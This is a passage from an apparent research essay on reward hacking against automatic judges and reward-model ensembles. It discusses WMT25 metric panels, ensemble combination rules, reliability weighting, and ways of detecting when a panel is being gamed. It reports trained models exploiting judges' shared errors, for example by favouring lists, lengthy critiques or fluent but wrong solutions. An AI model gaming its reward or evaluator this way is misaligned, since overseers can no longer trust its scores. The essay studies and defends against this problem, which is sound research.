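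Replacing the selecting metric with a panel leaves this ratio unchanged if all the errors, including the held-out metric's, are equally correlated. But the panel does increase the true gain. With the same numbers, selecting with four metrics improves quality by 21% more than selecting with one, and an unlimited number would improve it by 31% more. So the model predicts a modest benefit from the panel, which fits the experts' ratings, and predicts that a held-out neural metric will exaggerate that benefit. In this model, single-metric selection should also help a little. Either that help was too small to overcome the advantage of ordinary decoding, or the metrics' errors did not follow the normal distribution that the model assumes.

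*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a similar result from tuning a prompt against one judge. A prompt change that copied the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the share of explanations the judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. Quality doesn't fall in cases like this, so someone who watches only for a decline will miss the exploit.

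### Did weak metrics improve the panel?

The best of the panels that the experts rated included word-overlap metrics, which count the words or letter sequences that a translation shares with a reference. This is surprising because such metrics agree poorly with human ratings. In the preliminary WMT25 ranking, Kocmi and colleagues used one of them, chrF++, only for Bhojpuri and Maasai, the two languages with the least data, where nobody had shown that the better metrics worked.

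A weak judge can help if its errors differ from those of the other judges. If four neural metrics have errors with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, their average error has a variance of 0.85. Adding a word-overlap metric whose error has variance 2.25 and is uncorrelated with theirs lowers the variance of the average to 0.63. The variance would still fall if the new metric's error had a variance of 7. (This assumes that all five metrics respond equally strongly to quality, which favours word overlap.) An optimiser would also find it harder to exploit both kinds of metric with the same trick, since making a translation sound fluent can raise its neural score but does not in itself make it share more words with the other samples.

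The experts' preference for this panel is only suggestive, however. It was the best-rated of several similar panels, and the top rating in a group tends to be partly luck, so its rating is probably a little too high. It should be compared with the same panel without the word-overlap metrics, and a small lead over that panel could easily be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues' results also count against a general rule that adding weak judges helps, because adding weak models to three frontier judges made that panel more independent but no more accurate. There is reason to test word-overlap metrics in a translation panel, but not to assume that they help.

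### Mean rank against median rank

Kovacs and colleagues used only automatic metrics, not experts, to compare the four aggregation rules (mean, median, worst and 75th-percentile rank). This comparison can't establish which rule is best, because their main result is that neural metrics overrate translations chosen by other neural metrics, and the amount may differ between rules.

The rules also optimise for different things. Mean rank picks the translation with the best average rank across the panel's metrics, so it has an advantage when translations are evaluated with those metrics or closely related ones. Median rank can pick a translation that almost half of the metrics rank very low, and that translation will score badly on those metrics even if they are wrong. Worst rank will do well on whichever metric is hardest to satisfy. To find out which rule gives the best translations, people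 would have to rate what each one selects.

Human evaluation therefore supports using mean rank (Borda) to select the best of 128 outputs over ordinary decoding or selection by a single metric, but it does not show that mean rank withstands optimisation better than the median.

### What people thought of the WMT25 panel's favourites

WMT25 tested a panel under less controlled but more realistic conditions. Entrants knew that automatic metrics would be part of the evaluation, and many used such metrics to build their systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) counts eleven teams that used MBR decoding and nine that reported using quality estimation. For twenty-three submissions, teams trained the base model further, in some cases with preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The organisers then ranked the entries with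 a panel of five equally weighted judges, and professional annotators rated a subset.

The panel ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT, a seven-billion-parameter model, first for all but one language pair, but the annotators placed it considerably below the best systems. Its best result from them was a tie for first to third place, for English–Korean. The best system overall was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the organisers had simply prompted to translate. It beat every other model in 14 language pairs. The panel had ranked it second for English–Czech and eighth for English–Egyptian Arabic.

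The panel was partly right to rank Shy-hunyuan-MT highly. The model was the best entry among systems with open weights and at most 20 billion parameters, and it was in the top group for ten language pairs. But the panel ranked it above larger models that people preferred.

In the scores for Egyptian Arabic, all three learned metrics put Shy-hunyuan-MT first (tied with another system on CometKiwi), while both prompted language models put it seventh. GPT-4.1 ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first and Command A ranked it second. Changing the aggregation rule would not have helped, because Shy-hunyuan-MT wins on these scores under Borda, median rank, worst rank, Copeland and Kemeny. Kocmi and colleagues warn that scores from different learned metrics are often highly correlated. The learned metrics are three of the panel's five judges, so an optimiser can win most of the votes by satisfying only a preference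 they share.

### Did tuning to the metrics cause the gap?

One comparison in the contest comes close to an experiment. The organisers entered Command A unchanged, and a team entered CommandA-WMT, the same model with preference tuning and MBR decoding. The table shows both systems' scores for Egyptian Arabic. Higher is better for every judge.

| | Command A | CommandA-WMT |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 0.533 | 0.621 |
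| MetricX | −8.5 | −7.0 |
| XCOMET | 0.238 | 0.311 |
| Command A as judge | 75.8 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 80.0 | 75.4 |
| Panel's place out of 37 | 15th | 5th |
| Annotators' place | 3rd | 5th–6th at best |

The last entry is inferred from the results as a whole. The annotators' highest placing for CommandA-WMT in any language pair was fifth to sixth, for English–Czech, so they must have ranked it below the original model in Egyptian Arabic. The panel ranked this tuned version ten places above the original. Of the five judges, only GPT-4.1 was right about the direction of the change.

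I would expect this result if the team's methods had fitted the model to the metrics' errors. But it comes from a single language pair, and I expect Egyptian Arabic to be unusually hard for learned metrics because it is a dialect and much Arabic text is in the standard language. A metric biased towards standard Arabic would underrate good dialect translations even if nobody had optimised against it.

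The panel's errors have other possible explanations. The panel scored each paragraph separately, while the contest gave annotators whole documents, so a system that translates paragraph by paragraph can lose coherence without getting a lower panel score. In the speech section, the source texts were automatic transcripts containing errors. Kocmi and colleagues note that a system that translates what the speaker actually said may score lower because its output does not match the transcript. Both effects would favour some systems even without any tuning.

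Some systems that used metrics still translated well. Algharb and Wenyiil both used MBR decoding and quality estimation. Human annotators ranked Algharb first outright for English–Chinese and Wenyiil between first and third for English–Ukrainian. The human results support the organisers' concern that the panel's scores were inflated for some systems, but they do not show how much of the inflation came from tuning.

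### A case where the mean did better than the median

In the English–Czech scores, mean and median rank differ sharply for Laniqo, a system that used MBR decoding and quality estimation. It came second on XCOMET, fifth on CometKiwi and joint sixth on MetricX, but both prompted judges ranked it about 30th. The annotators agreed more with the prompted judges. Laniqo's best place with them in any language pair was between 12th and 17th.

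Laniqo ranks 14th by mean rank, close to its place in the official panel ranking. By median rank it ties for fifth with three other systems, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, because the median is unaffected by how far down the two prompted judges placed it. Borda's sensitivity to a strongly dissenting minority was an advantage here. One system is too little evidence for preferring the mean in general, but panels of translation metrics often have a majority of related members, so this is unlikely to be the only such case.

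### When the panel decides what people see

The WMT25 panel also chose which systems the annotators would rate. The organisers first reserved places for the eight best small open systems, then filled the rest with the highest-ranked systems of any kind, usually for a total of 18 per language pair. If the panel underrated a system badly enough, the annotators would not rate it, so their ratings could not reveal the error.

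IRB-MT nearly missed human evaluation for Egyptian Arabic. It relied on prompting and reasoning with an unmodified 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. The panel ranked it 22nd, but human annotators ranked it seventh. It reached the annotators only because some places were reserved for small systems, and five systems that the panel had ranked higher were left out. Human ratings correct a panel's mistakes only among the outputs that people see, and a panel that rewards tuned systems will tend to select those systems for human evaluation.

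*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) reports that its translation re-ranking method correlates much better with human judgement than standard metric-based selection. That is encouraging, but Landesberg's experiments showed that a judge with a respectable overall correlation can still be poor at picking the best candidate.

### Ensembles of reward models

Work on training against panels began with reward models. An ensemble is a panel of reward models that usually share a design and training data and differ in their random starting points. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the members' scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ into one reward:

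- The mean score.
- The lowest score, which they call worst-case optimisation.
- The mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance of the members' scores, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation. A larger $\lambda$ penalises disagreement more.

The table applies them to four invented answers, with $\lambda$ set to 0.1.

| Answer | True quality | Members' scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
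|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: one member overrates it | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 10 | 4.4 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Q: all members are right | 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| R: one member underrates it | 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 1 | 5.0 | 1 | 4.6 |
| S: all members overrate it | 2 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8.0 | 8 | 8.0 |

Between P and Q, the mean picks the worse answer because one member's error is large enough to outweigh the other four members. Coste and colleagues object to the mean for this reason, since a model in training can raise its reward by exploiting a single faulty member. The lowest score and the penalised mean both pick Q. Between Q and R, the lowest score picks the worse answer because one member has wrongly marked R down, while the penalised mean picks R. All three methods rank S first, although it is the worst of the four answers.

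Coste and colleagues argue that using the lowest score prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. They are right about overstatement, because the lowest score cannot exceed an answer's quality if some member's score does not. But the lowest score does not limit regret, as the choice between Q and R shows, and the condition must hold for every answer that training discovers. The members' scores must also share a zero point. If one reward model happens to score everything five points lower than the others, its scores alone determine every comparison.

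### What ensembles achieved in training

Coste and colleagues measured over-optimisation using Gao, Schulman and Hilton's design, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human judgement. In some runs, they deliberately made a quarter of the gold model's preference labels wrong.

The experiments used best-of-K selection and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. With best-of-K selection, the two conservative methods practically eliminated over-optimisation and improved performance by up to 70%. With PPO, they always reduced over-optimisation and performed better than a single reward model. Adding a small penalty on KL divergence prevented over-optimisation without reducing performance.

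*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested an ensemble that takes less compute, made of one reward model with three separate output layers. It used PPO to train a 1.3-billion-parameter language model for 15 epochs, long enough to make over-optimisation visible, and measured quality with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. When the target was a single ordinary reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. The ensemble of output layers and an ensemble of three separate reward models both reduced this problem and reached similar gold scores. The three output layers shared the rest of the model and needed one epoch of reward training, compared with three for each separate model.

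That result is good for cost, but it also suggests that the three separate models were not very independent. If they had provided substantially different information, they would probably have beaten three outputs from the same model.

The gold model also limits what these experiments can show. Every reward model was trained on the gold model's preferences, so any bias in those preferences counts as quality. If the gold model scores long answers higher, a trained model that writes ever longer answers will appear to improve. The remaining errors come mostly from limited data, wrong labels and random starting points, and these vary more between ensemble members than a bias in the original labels would. The design therefore favours ensembles, and the near-elimination of over-optimisation should not be expected against human judgement.

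### Errors that every member shared

Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles in both reinforcement learning and re-ranking in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), and reached a more cautious conclusion. Reward models that performed about equally well on ordinary data gave very different rewards once a language model had been optimised. Optimising against one reward model often failed to improve the score from another, even when both had been trained on the same data. A calibration set drawn from ordinary outputs would not have shown this difference.

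Ensembles did better than single reward models. They generalised better when their members had been both pretrained and fine-tuned with different random seeds than when only the seed for fine-tuning, the last and much shorter stage of training, differed. In terms of the earlier formula, separate pretraining lowers the correlation between the members' errors, which leaves less shared error for the language model to exploit.

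But even these ensembles did not stop the language model from exploiting errors that all the members made. In one task, it formatted more and more of its answers as lists because every reward model gave lists higher scores. Taking the lowest score doesn't help if that score is also too high. A variance penalty may even do harm, since it favours answers that the members score similarly, and an error they all make to the same degree carries no penalty.

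Later work has mostly kept the conservative methods. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the lowest score and the penalised mean for its ensembles, but not the plain mean, on the grounds that the other two have proved more effective. In translation, by contrast, the experts' ratings supported the plain mean of ranks. The two findings are compatible because ranks limit how much one judge can contribute, while a single extreme score from a reward model can determine the mean.

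## Do reliability weights hold under optimisation?

The panels in those experiments did not give more weight to judges that had done well against trusted labels. Such weighting changes how much an optimiser gains by fooling each judge, and it can make a panel perform worse than it would with equal votes if the most trusted judge loses its accuracy. Experiments on single judges suggest that more reliable judges are somewhat harder to fool, though there are large exceptions. Nobody appears to have published a test of reliability-weighted rankings when a model is trained against them.

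### The panel of three after optimisation

Take the earlier panel of judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. Its log-odds weights let the first judge decide every case, so the weighted panel was right 90% of the time, compared with 86.8% for a simple majority. Now suppose that optimisation lowers the first judge's accuracy to $p$ and leaves the other two alone, and that nobody updates the weights. The weighted panel is then right with probability $p$. A simple majority is right if the first judge and at least one other are right, or if the first is wrong and both others are right:

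$$0.91p + 0.49(1-p) = 0.49 + 0.42p.$$

If $p$ falls to 0.5, the weighted panel is right 50% of the time and the simple majority 70%. The two are equal at $p = 0.49/0.58$, or about 0.845, so the weights stop helping once the first judge's accuracy has fallen five and a half points from 0.9. If the original 0.9 was estimated from 30 labels, its standard error would be just as large as that drop.

The table adds cases in which the other judges lose accuracy too.

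| Accuracies after optimisation | Original weights | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 (no change) | 90.0% | 86.8% |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 | 70.0% | 69.6% |
| 0.85, 0.55, 0.55 | 85.0% | 72.3% |

In the fourth row, every judge has lost half its advantage over a coin toss, and the old weights are still as good as equal votes. In the last row, the weaker judges have lost the most, and the weights help more than they did at the start. The weights fail when the first judge loses much more accuracy than the others, but these rows show that a general loss of accuracy does not make them wrong.

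### Why the heaviest judge is the most exposed

One reason to expect this is that a judge's accuracy on a calibration set may not carry over once a model is trained to produce answers the judge rates highly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tracked one judge through such training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a fixed judge of whether each solution was right. An answer checker established which solutions were actually right, and its results were used only for evaluation. They measured the judge's performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient, the ordinary correlation between verdict and truth when both are coded as 0 or 1.

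The coefficient fell steadily during training while the reward rose. The trained model's accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined. Any weight based on the judge's performance at the start would soon have been too high. The reward was the average of eight verdicts from the judge on each solution, but averaging only reduces random variation, not errors the judge makes every time.

The other reason is that the reward for fooling a judge grows with its weight. The first judge holds 56% of the total weight on the panel of three and each of the others holds 22%. If the panel averages scores with these weights, a trick that adds a point to the first judge's score raises the reward by 0.56, and the same trick on another judge raises it by 0.22. With votes the contrast is sharper. Suppose a trick makes one judge always prefer the worse answer:

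| Judge that the trick fools | Weighted vote still right | Simple majority still right |
|---|---|---|
| The 0.9 judge | 0% | 49% |
| One of the 0.7 judges | 90% | 63% |

If tricks fooled judges at random, the two rules would do about equally well (60% against 58% on average). But an optimiser keeps only the tricks that raise its reward. Under the weighted vote, fooling the first judge alone always wins, and fooling one or both of the weaker judges gains nothing. Training will therefore reinforce tricks that fool the first judge.

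The weighted median and weighted Kemeny reproduce the ranking of any judge with more than half the weight, so they offer no more protection than the weighted vote. Weighted Borda offers some protection, but with 128 candidates, fooling the first judge can still move a candidate's weighted mean rank by up to 72 places, compared with 42 if the three judges have equal weights.

### Are reliable judges harder to fool?

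The argument so far treats all judges as equally easy to exploit. A judge that makes fewer mistakes may also leave fewer for an optimiser to find, and in that case its large weight protects against exploitation. Kenton and colleagues' results support this view, because the trained model exploited a weaker judge faster.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) makes a broader comparison, covering 12 pairings of a model and a judge with two to four training runs for each. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems, using one fixed judge at a time as the only source of reward. The judge was given the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and the reward rose with its confidence that the solution was right.

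Before training, Wang measured each judge's AUC on the model's own answers and set a pass mark that let through 80% of the right ones. During training, he tracked the share of wrong answers that passed. The last column of the table shows the rise in that share as a fraction of the largest rise possible, averaged over training steps 101 to 150. A value of 0 means the share did not rise, and 1 means the judge passed every wrong answer.

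| Judge | Model in training | AUC before | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted later | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 22% | 54% | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 36% | 78% | 0.65 |
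| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 55% | 99% | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 54% | 91% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 56% | 98% | 0.97 |

Judges with a higher AUC were less deeply fooled (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Wang warns that the interval is too narrow because it treats the pairings as independent, although they share judges and models. Within each family of judges, the larger one was also more robust.

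But the exceptions are large enough to matter for weighting. The judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters had AUCs between 0.83 and 0.89, but their fooled fractions ranged from 0.37 to 0.85. Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same AUC, yet their fooled fractions against the same model ended at 0.82 and 0.67. Every judge also became much worse. Even the best one went from accepting one in six wrong answers to accepting nearly half of them.

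These figures also allow a rough check of the three-judge argument. If right and wrong answers are equally common, the three large judges start with accuracies of 82% (Qwen), 77% (OLMo-2) and 76% (Llama) on the smaller model's answers at Wang's pass marks. After training, the judges' accuracies can be at most 76% (Qwen), 62% (Llama) and 56% (OLMo-2), even if they pass every right answer. If training puts equal pressure on every judge, Qwen should therefore get an even larger share of the weight than its calibration suggested. If it puts pressure only on Qwen, Qwen's accuracy drops to roughly where the other two started, and the three judges should get roughly equal votes.

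Which case is closer to a real panel depends partly on whether answers that fool one judge also fool others. Wang used Llama 3.2 3B to rescore wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama, while those that had fooled the two stronger ones partly fooled it (fractions of 0.07 to 0.36). So the assumption that optimisation does not affect the other judges is too favourable to them.

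A likely reason is that several judges can easily miss the same ordinary mistake. The answers that fooled judges were fluent solutions with mistakes of this kind, and contained no strange symbols or hidden instructions. In one that the strongest judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. Wang examined 220 such answers and found that the first error was a wrong approach to the problem in 127 and an arithmetic slip in 54.

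Wang looked for a measure of reliability that predicts resistance better than AUC, but the best candidate did not beat AUC on new judges. He screened eight candidates on the first eight pairings. The winner, which measured how steeply an answer's chance of being right rose with the judge's score, had a correlation of 0.95 with the fooled fraction, compared with 0.76 for AUC. He then committed to predictions for three new judges before training against them. AUC put all three in the right order, while the new measure put one pair in the wrong order. Three judges are too few to establish which measure predicts better, since a random guess would order them correctly one time in six.

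The study is also limited because judges answered yes or no without reasoning first, the training had no penalty on divergence, and the models in training were tiny by current standards. It cannot establish whether a judge's own quality or its lead over the model in training protects it from exploitation. This matters for weights because the lead shrinks as the model improves. Wang also cites work by Huang and colleagues in which more accurate mathematics verifiers were still exploited, especially after fine-tuning, so he limits his result to judges used without further training.

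### Six rules under best-of-K selection

Wang's judges each worked alone. Afrin and Shihab compared ways of combining five reward models when the panel had to choose among 32 answers to a school mathematics problem. They fitted each rule on one set of prompts and tested it on another 120, with an exact check of the final answer as the measure of quality. The six rules were:

- the plain mean of the scores
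- the best single judge, as identified on the fitting data
- the lowest score
- the mean with a penalty for disagreement
- a weighted mean based on the covariance of the judges' errors, with no negative weights
- CARE, the method that tries to separate quality from shared biases

Using only the best single judge is the extreme case of reliability weighting, since that judge gets all the weight. It had the lowest quality of the six, 2.5 percentage points below the plain mean (interval from 6.7 points below to 0.8 above). CARE was 0.8 points below the mean, and the weighted rules were 0.8 points above it. The intervals for all these differences include zero. With 120 prompts, a difference of 0.8 points is one prompt and 2.5 points is three.

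The rules differed more clearly in how much they overrated their choices. After correction for each prompt's general level, the best single judge overstated the quality of its choices by 0.104 more than the plain mean did (interval 0.067 to 0.144). Every alternative to the plain mean except covariance weighting overstated quality more than the mean did. Using all five judges raised quality by 2.8 points and reduced overstatement by 0.107 compared with using one judge, averaged over every choice of that judge.

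These results fit the concern about concentrating weight, but they are weak evidence about quality. The generator, a model with 360 million parameters, solved only 3% of the problems on a typical attempt. For most prompts, none of its 32 answers was right, so no rule could do better than another. The test also involved selection without training, and none of the six rules was a Borda count or a median rank weighted by accuracy.

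### Evidence from training

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a model, or tunes a prompt, against a Borda count or median rank that weights judges by their measured accuracy. Such an experiment could exist under another name, since researchers describe combined rewards in many ways. Related work leaves out either the weights or the training.

Among papers that combine rankings, *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) comes closest to addressing this question. Each judge sees the whole group of candidate answers and ranks them, with ties allowed. The training program turns the ranks into scores, combines them across judges, ranks the candidates again and converts the result into a reward. The judges therefore don't need a common scale. However, one candidate always comes out ahead even if all are bad, so the program skips the update when every candidate in a group fails a basic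 check. The paper notes that the scores express only preferences within a group, not success at the task. A rising reward therefore can't be read as progress, and comparing weighted with unweighted ranks would need an outside measure of quality.

*EvoLM* (2026) trains models with marking criteria that evolve alongside them. It compared five ways of turning the verdicts of five small judges into a reward, including averaging the scores, majority voting and penalising disagreement. None used reliability weights. The extra judges did not improve the training signal. Averaging scores did particularly badly, with 37.9% on a test of the resulting criteria, compared with 46.2% for the best panel rule. The paper attributes this to the judges using their scales differently, which destroyed the order of the answers. Using ranks would remove that problem, but *EvoLM* did not test them.

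Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, used labelled data to learn weights for the criteria on which a single judge marks answers. In nine of ten comparisons, the learned weights put more groups of fixed answers in exactly the right order than equal weights did. But Fan and colleagues used only equal weights when they trained a model, so their results do not show what happens once a model adapts to learned weights.

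### Capping what one judge can contribute

The simplest protection is to cap each judge's share of the weight. On the panel of three, any cap below one half turns the weighted vote into a simple majority. The majority is 3.2 points less accurate than the weighted vote if the first judge's accuracy stays at 0.9, and 20 points more accurate if it falls to 0.5. The cap therefore raises expected accuracy if the chance of such a fall is more than about 14%.

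Without a cap, a larger panel limits the damage only slightly. If the panel has one judge with accuracy 0.9 and four with accuracy 0.7, the first judge holds 39% of the weight, and the others can outvote it only if all four agree. If the first judge's accuracy then falls to 0.5 while the weights stay fixed, the weighted panel is right 62% of the time, compared with 78% for a simple majority.

The closest experimental evidence is about caps on scores, not weights. Fan and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write, with one judge marking each answer on 31 or 32 criteria. For each group of eight answers, they pooled all the marks, split them into a low and a high cluster, and took the median of each. They then moved any mark outside the range between the two medians to the nearer median, so no single criterion could contribute more than the distance between them.

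On WritingBench, where a separate model scores answers from 10 to 100, the untrained model got 43.3. Training on uncapped marks raised this to 45.8, and training on capped marks raised it to 52.2. Converting the marks to probabilities, which also limits them but uses the same curve throughout training, gave 48.5. This suggests that limiting the marks and adjusting the limit to current answers both helped, although the two methods differ in other ways. The scores are not human judgements, and the experiment does not show whether a cap would protect a panel when an optimiser has fooled one of its judges.

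Fan and colleagues also tried using correct labels to rescale the marks so that every criterion had equal influence. In one test this lowered the share of groups in the right order from 75.3% to 70.3%, because stretching the marks for a criterion that the judge can barely assess also amplifies their noise. A cap avoids this by leaving ordinary marks unchanged. For panels, this suggests limiting the strong judge's influence without inflating the weak judges' scores.

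### Taking the lowest score

Worst-case scoring removes the incentive to attack the heaviest judge, because an answer must satisfy every judge to earn a high reward. Suppose the three judges pass good answers and reject bad ones at their stated accuracies, until a trick makes the first judge pass every bad answer. The weighted panel then passes all bad answers, a simple majority passes 51% of them, and a rule requiring all three judges to pass an answer lets through 9%.

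Requiring all three judges to pass an answer lets even the least reliable one veto it. Even before any optimisation, only 44% of good answers would pass all three judges. The rule also ignores what the calibration set showed about which judges are more reliable.

Coste and colleagues found that taking the lowest score worked well for reward models of similar quality, where a veto does less harm. In Afrin and Shihab's test with more varied judges, this rule chose answers about as good as the mean did. Its inflation was higher than the mean's, which is surprising for a cautious rule. But Afrin and Shihab adjusted for each rule's average score before comparing inflation, so a rule got no credit for scoring everything low.

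### Measuring reliability again during training

If the weights are wrong because outputs have changed, one can label a sample of current outputs and calculate new weights. *EvoRS* (2026) argues for this, saying that a reward can be accurate on a fixed set of answers and still become uninformative as the model changes. To stay informative, the reward must distinguish between the model's current answers to the same question.

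The updated weights can rescue the panel of three. If the first judge falls to 0.5, its new log-odds weight is zero and the panel returns to 70%. If it falls to 0.3, its weight becomes negative and the panel reaches 78%. The old weights would give 30%. (Negative weights are risky in training, since the model can then earn reward by displeasing the judge.)

The main expense is labelling answers. A sample of 20 labelled answers is enough to detect a fall in a judge's accuracy from 0.9 to 0.5. Detecting a fall to 0.845, where the weights stop helping, takes about 170 if the difference must be two standard errors. The same labelled answers work for every judge, so a larger panel doesn't need more of them, but each update requires a new set. Kenton and colleagues point out that anyone with correct labels for a task would use them directly as the reward. That is true of an automatic checker, but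 a few hundred human labels, though too few to train a model, may be enough to set three weights.

Estimating reliability from agreement between judges needs no labels and works in the simplest case. If the first judge's accuracy falls to 0.5 and the others stay independent at 0.7, the first agrees with each of the others half the time, and the earlier formula correctly gives it an accuracy of 0.5. But a trick that fools two judges together raises the weight of both, as copying a judge did in the earlier example.

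New weights also change which errors the optimiser exploits. Once the first judge loses its influence, training favours outputs that exploit the other two and no longer penalises mistakes that only the first judge would catch. Anyone who updates the weights therefore has to keep updating them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) applies the same idea to a single reward model. A large model checks current outputs for signs of exploitation and proposes penalties, which the training program adds to the reward and later retires. In a run on clinical counselling, it discovered 20 penalties. Because the large model replaces human labels in deciding what counts as exploitation, errors that it shares with the reward model can survive.

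Kenton and colleagues doubt that updating the reward will keep working as models become more capable, and prefer to make the judge harder to fool. In their debate method, a second copy of the model criticises each solution before the judge decides. The judge's correlation with the truth stayed stable for much longer, and the trained model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% (training on correct labels reached 77.3%). The method needed slower training and a strict word limit on criticism. Without the limit, the critic also learned to exploit the judge, by writing at length.

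### The weighted majority algorithm

Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm, from the late 1980s, updates the weights after every labelled comparison. It makes no assumption about where the comparisons come from, so its guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses them. It works as follows:

1. Give every judge a weight of 1.
2. Choose the answer with more total weight behind it.
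3. Obtain the correct label and halve the weight of every judge that was wrong.
4. Repeat for the next comparison.

Whenever the panel errs, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls to at most three quarters of what it was. The total can never be less than the weight of the best judge, which is $2^{-m}$ after $m$ mistakes. With $N$ judges, the number of panel mistakes $M$ therefore satisfies $N(3/4)^M \ge 2^{-m}$, which gives

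$$M \le 2.41\,(m + \log_2 N).$$

If the best of three judges makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 comparisons, the panel makes at most 244. If the best judge makes 300, the bound is 726, which is more than the 500 mistakes expected from tossing a coin. A randomised version follows one judge per comparison, picked with probability proportional to its weight. With a well-chosen penalty for mistakes, its expected number of mistakes is at most about 116 in the first case and 327 in the second.

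A judge with a long good record can cause many wrong decisions before its weight falls. Suppose one of three judges makes 10 mistakes in the first 100 comparisons and the other two make 30 each. The first judge's weight is then about a million times that of each of the others. If its accuracy drops to 0.5 while theirs stays at 0.7, it takes roughly another 95 labelled comparisons before the other two can outvote it, and until then the panel is right only half the time. Littlestone and Warmuth describe a variant that stops reducing a weight once it is a small enough share of the total. With a floor of 1%, the other two could outvote the first judge after it makes about six more mistakes, but poor judges would always keep some influence.

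The algorithm needs a correct label for every comparison that updates the weights, for as long as optimisation continues. Its guarantee also compares the panel with the best judge only on the comparisons that arose. In training, the panel's mistakes affect the next batch of answers, and the guarantee does not cover how the model would have developed under a different reward.

Most importantly, the original guarantee is only useful if one judge stays good throughout. Suppose the optimiser exploits three judges in turn, each for a third of the run. A judge is right 10% of the time while it is being exploited and 90% of the time otherwise. Overall, each judge is right on 63% of comparisons, and the guarantee only ensures accuracy not too much worse than that. A majority vote with fixed, equal weights would be right 83% of the time, because two of the three judges are sound at every moment.

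## How can one tell that a panel is being gamed?

An optimiser games a panel when it raises the panel's score by exploiting the judges' errors instead of improving the outputs. The score rises in both cases, so one has to compare it with something else, such as the spread of the judges' verdicts, a judge that took no part in the optimisation, or trusted labels. Each comparison detects only some errors.

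### Disagreement among the judges

Disagreement is the cheapest check because the judges' scores already exist. Once the scores are on a common scale, Afrin and Shihab measure disagreement about an answer by the variance of the $J$ judges' scores around their mean $R$:

$$D = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}(r_j - R)^2.$$

Disagreement between judges, $D$, reveals only errors that differ from judge to judge. Suppose four judges give an answer the same score, and then a trick adds four points to one judge's score. $D$ rises from 0 to 3, and the panel overrates the answer by one point. If the trick instead adds four points to every judge's score, the panel overrates the answer by four points, but $D$ stays at 0.

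Suppose each of $J$ judges has error $c + u_j$, where $c$ is shared, $u_j$ is specific to the judge, and all these terms are independent. The expected disagreement is then $\frac{J-1}{J}\mathrm{Var}(u_j)$, and the variance of the panel's mean error is $\mathrm{Var}(c) + \mathrm{Var}(u_j)/J$. The table compares three panels of four judges, in which each judge has a total error variance of 1.

| Shared part of each judge's error variance | Expected disagreement | Variance of the panel's mean error |
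|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Half | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Nine tenths | 0.08 | 0.93 |

The panel whose judges disagree most has the smallest error. Discarding outputs on which the judges disagree can therefore backfire, because it removes cases that averaging would correct and keeps those that every judge gets wrong. Some disagreement is also harmless, as when one judge is unusually harsh on every response to a prompt.

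Rising disagreement about the panel's winners is worth investigating, because the optimiser may have found a weakness in one judge. Falling disagreement is ambiguous, because the outputs may have improved or may now appeal to a taste that all the judges share.

Disagreement has not proved a good guide to choosing training data either. In a pilot, Afrin and Shihab trained one small model on preferences from the prompts with the most disagreement and another on preferences from random prompts. A held-out judge scored the first model 0.023 higher on average, but with only three runs of each, the interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069, which includes zero.

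### Why the panel's own scores cannot reveal shared error

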